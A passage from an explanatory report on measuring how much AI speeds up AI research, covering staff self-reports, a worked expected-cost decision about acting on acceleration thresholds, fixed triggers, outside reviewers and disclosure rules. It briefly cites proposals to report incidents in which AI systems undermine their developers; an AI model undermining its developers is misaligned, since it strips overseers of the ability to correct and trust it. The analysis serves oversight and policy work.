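Measurements of the pace of research have also become part of the debate over whether to slow AI development. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He also wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. Brinsa notes that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down.

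When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, AP (2026) connected it to these calls and reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies to well-defined tasks and has a wide range, but a lawmaker who saw only the short version would not know this. We can still only infer how much such figures influence legislation.

Lawmakers who overestimate the acceleration may impose restrictions that delay AI's benefits for little gain in safety, while those who underestimate it may act too late. If AI had doubled the pace of progress, lawmakers who took 18 months to write a rule would finish it after three years' worth of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress can push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

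### A worked decision

Suppose staff at a company report a 4x uplift, and the company's best guess is that this overstates the true serial labour acceleration by a factor of 2.5. That factor is close to the ratio between the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported and Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x. The company's best guess for the true acceleration is then 1.6x, far below the 5.3x that would double the pace of progress according to Redwood's formula.

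The company is also unsure about the factor of 2.5, and can express this uncertainty by treating the factor's logarithm as following a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.5, there is a two-in-three chance that the factor is between 1.5 and 4.1. If it is 0.8, the range widens to between 1.1 and 5.6. For progress to have doubled, the true acceleration must exceed the best guess by ln(5.3 ÷ 1.6), or about 1.2, on the log scale. That is 2.4 standard deviations in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

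Suppose that missing a threshold crossing is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If p is the chance of having crossed the threshold, the expected harm of doing nothing is 20 × p, and the expected harm of acting is 1 × (1 − p). Acting has the lower expected harm when p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

| Standard deviation | Chance of having crossed | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
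|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1% | 0.17 | 0.99 | Do nothing |
| 0.8 | About 7% | 1.34 | 0.93 | Act |

The costs are multiples of the cost of one false alarm. The best guess is 1.6x in both rows, but the company should act only in the second, where it is less sure how much to discount the reports. Both choices would be the same for any cost ratio between about 14 and 120, so the company doesn't need to know that the ratio is exactly 20.

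The size of the discount matters less here, within limits. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the company should do nothing as long as its best guess for the discount factor is above about 1.7. If its best guess is 1.5, the error in METR's first trial, the chance that the company has crossed the threshold is about 8%, and it should act.

Staff reported an uplift of 4x, so the company can have crossed 5.3x only if they underestimated it, reporting about three-quarters of the true figure or less. The freelancers in the web-server trial seemed to underestimate AI's help by more than that, which is a reason not to consider only exaggeration and put the chance at zero.

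The existing trials can't show which standard deviation is right, because only two allow a comparison. In those two, tasks took about 1.5 times and 0.65 times as long as people believed. The logarithms of those ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is between 0.5 and 0.8, but this doesn't include the uncertainty about whether staff were reporting the right kind of uplift.

This calculation also shows what better evidence is worth. In the second row, a company that acts has a 93% chance of raising a false alarm. A study that settled the question would let the company avoid false alarms, so it would be worth up to 0.93 times the cost of one. In the first row, the study would be worth at most 0.17 times that cost.

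### Comparing the responses

A company could **act on the upper end of the range** instead of the best guess. In the example, there is a 5% chance that the true acceleration is above 3.6x if the standard deviation is 0.5, or above 6.0x if it is 0.8. A rule to act whenever this upper figure exceeds 5.3x would give the same decisions as the table. The rule also gives companies a reason to measure uplift more accurately, since poor measurement leads to more false alarms. But a company could avoid acting by claiming to be more certain than it is, so an outsider should check the range as well as the best guess.

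OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it restricted its model Astra because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The restriction therefore reduced OpenAI's overall use of computing power only slightly, although it may have delayed work on its best model. Restricting one model may thus do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

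Requiring two independent kinds of evidence can greatly reduce uncertainty. Suppose a company's first estimate is 1.6x, with a 7% chance that it has crossed the threshold. If a separate measurement with a standard deviation of 0.5 also gives 1.6x, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If that measurement gives 4x instead, the chance rises to about 10%.

Relying on two kinds of evidence works only if they don't share the same errors. A survey and interviews with the same staff could both be wrong because of the same mistaken belief. METR's pilot on a fixed research task is more independent of a survey because it measured what people achieved. However, the 1.8x speedup it found was only relative to an older model.

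The company also has to decide what to do when the two kinds of evidence disagree. Suppose each independently has a 70% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the company acts only when both indicate a crossing, it will catch 49% of crossings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If it acts when either does, it will catch 91%, with a false alarm rate of 19%. With a 7% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and the same 20-to-1 costs, acting on either has less than half the expected cost of waiting for both. A company should therefore require both kinds of evidence before concluding that a model is below a threshold, but only one before taking precautions.

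**Fixing triggers in advance** makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. A trigger should consist of a measurement, the level at which the company will act, and the response, such as stopping research on a more capable model until outside reviewers have examined the case. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop if it finds an unacceptable risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, but that promise isn't tied to a specific measurement of the risk.

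A fixed trigger can become outdated, as Anthropic's research tests did. When a company changes a trigger, it could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results, to limit the temptation to move the trigger because a model is about to cross it.

**Outside reviewers** have less reason than the company to reach a convenient answer, but they need time and access. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. A review this quick can inform a release, but it depends heavily on the company. METR's later assessment took 11 weeks, about the time between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so a thorough review may finish after the next model is in use. Continuous access would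 help with both problems, but it would take more of the company's staff time and increase the risk of leaks.

The last response is to **publish the measurements**. Outsiders could then follow trends across several models and compare companies that use the same methods. OpenAI already publishes some of its figures and says that it and other companies should be required to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI.

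Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. Reports could include how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems undermine their developers, and how companies divide their computing power and spending. They also suggest that independent organisations design shared surveys, which would make companies' answers easier to compare.

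*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The paper describes a two-level disclosure system in which governments would get sensitive details and the public would get general figures. Disclosure could be voluntary or mandatory at either level. The paper also suggests protecting employees who report serious dangers that break no law, since many whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct.

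Mandatory disclosure also has drawbacks. Some participants with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally. Legal duties could lead companies to have lawyers control what they share, or require companies to keep reporting outdated figures. Voluntary disclosure avoids these problems, but it lets a company choose figures that make it look good to investors. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that new transparency rules in the European Union and California did little to cover signs of automated AI research.

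Toner and colleagues list AI researchers' impressions among the most valuable and easiest signs to collect, but note that these impressions sometimes mislead. A company's survey would therefore be most useful if the company also published any comparison with measured results. Experts may still disagree about what the figures mean. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute over how fast AI research will accelerate, because the two sides make different assumptions about how that research works.

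### Whether errors in self-reports matter enough

One could object that a company shouldn't spend much effort correcting self-reports when it knows so little about how staff speed affects progress. The worked decision gives this objection some support. The next table keeps the best guess of 1.6x but varies the acceleration needed to double progress, to reflect different views of how much research depends on labour.

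| Acceleration needed | Chance of having crossed, standard deviation 0.5 | Chance of having crossed, standard deviation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 5% | 15% |
| 5.3x | 1% | 7% |
| 8x | Less than 0.1% | 2% |
| 40x | Almost zero | Less than 0.01% |

If doubling progress takes 40x, as Anthropic estimated in April, no plausible error in the survey would justify action. If it takes 3.7x, the company should act if the error's standard deviation is 0.8, and the decision is borderline if it is 0.5. A company that doesn't know which figure is right still can't ignore the survey. If it considers 3.7x, 5.3x and 8x equally likely, the average chance of having crossed the threshold is about 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 8% with 0.8, so the decision still depends on how well the company knows the error in its staff's estimates.

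The objection is stronger when evaluators can measure the pace of progress directly, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. They then don't have to convert staff speed into progress, but they still need to find out how much of any acceleration AI caused, and staff interviews may help with that. The effect of staff speed on overall progress matters much less for deciding how much to review AI's work or estimating when safety research will be finished. An error in a safety team's estimate of its own uplift leads directly to an error in its schedule.
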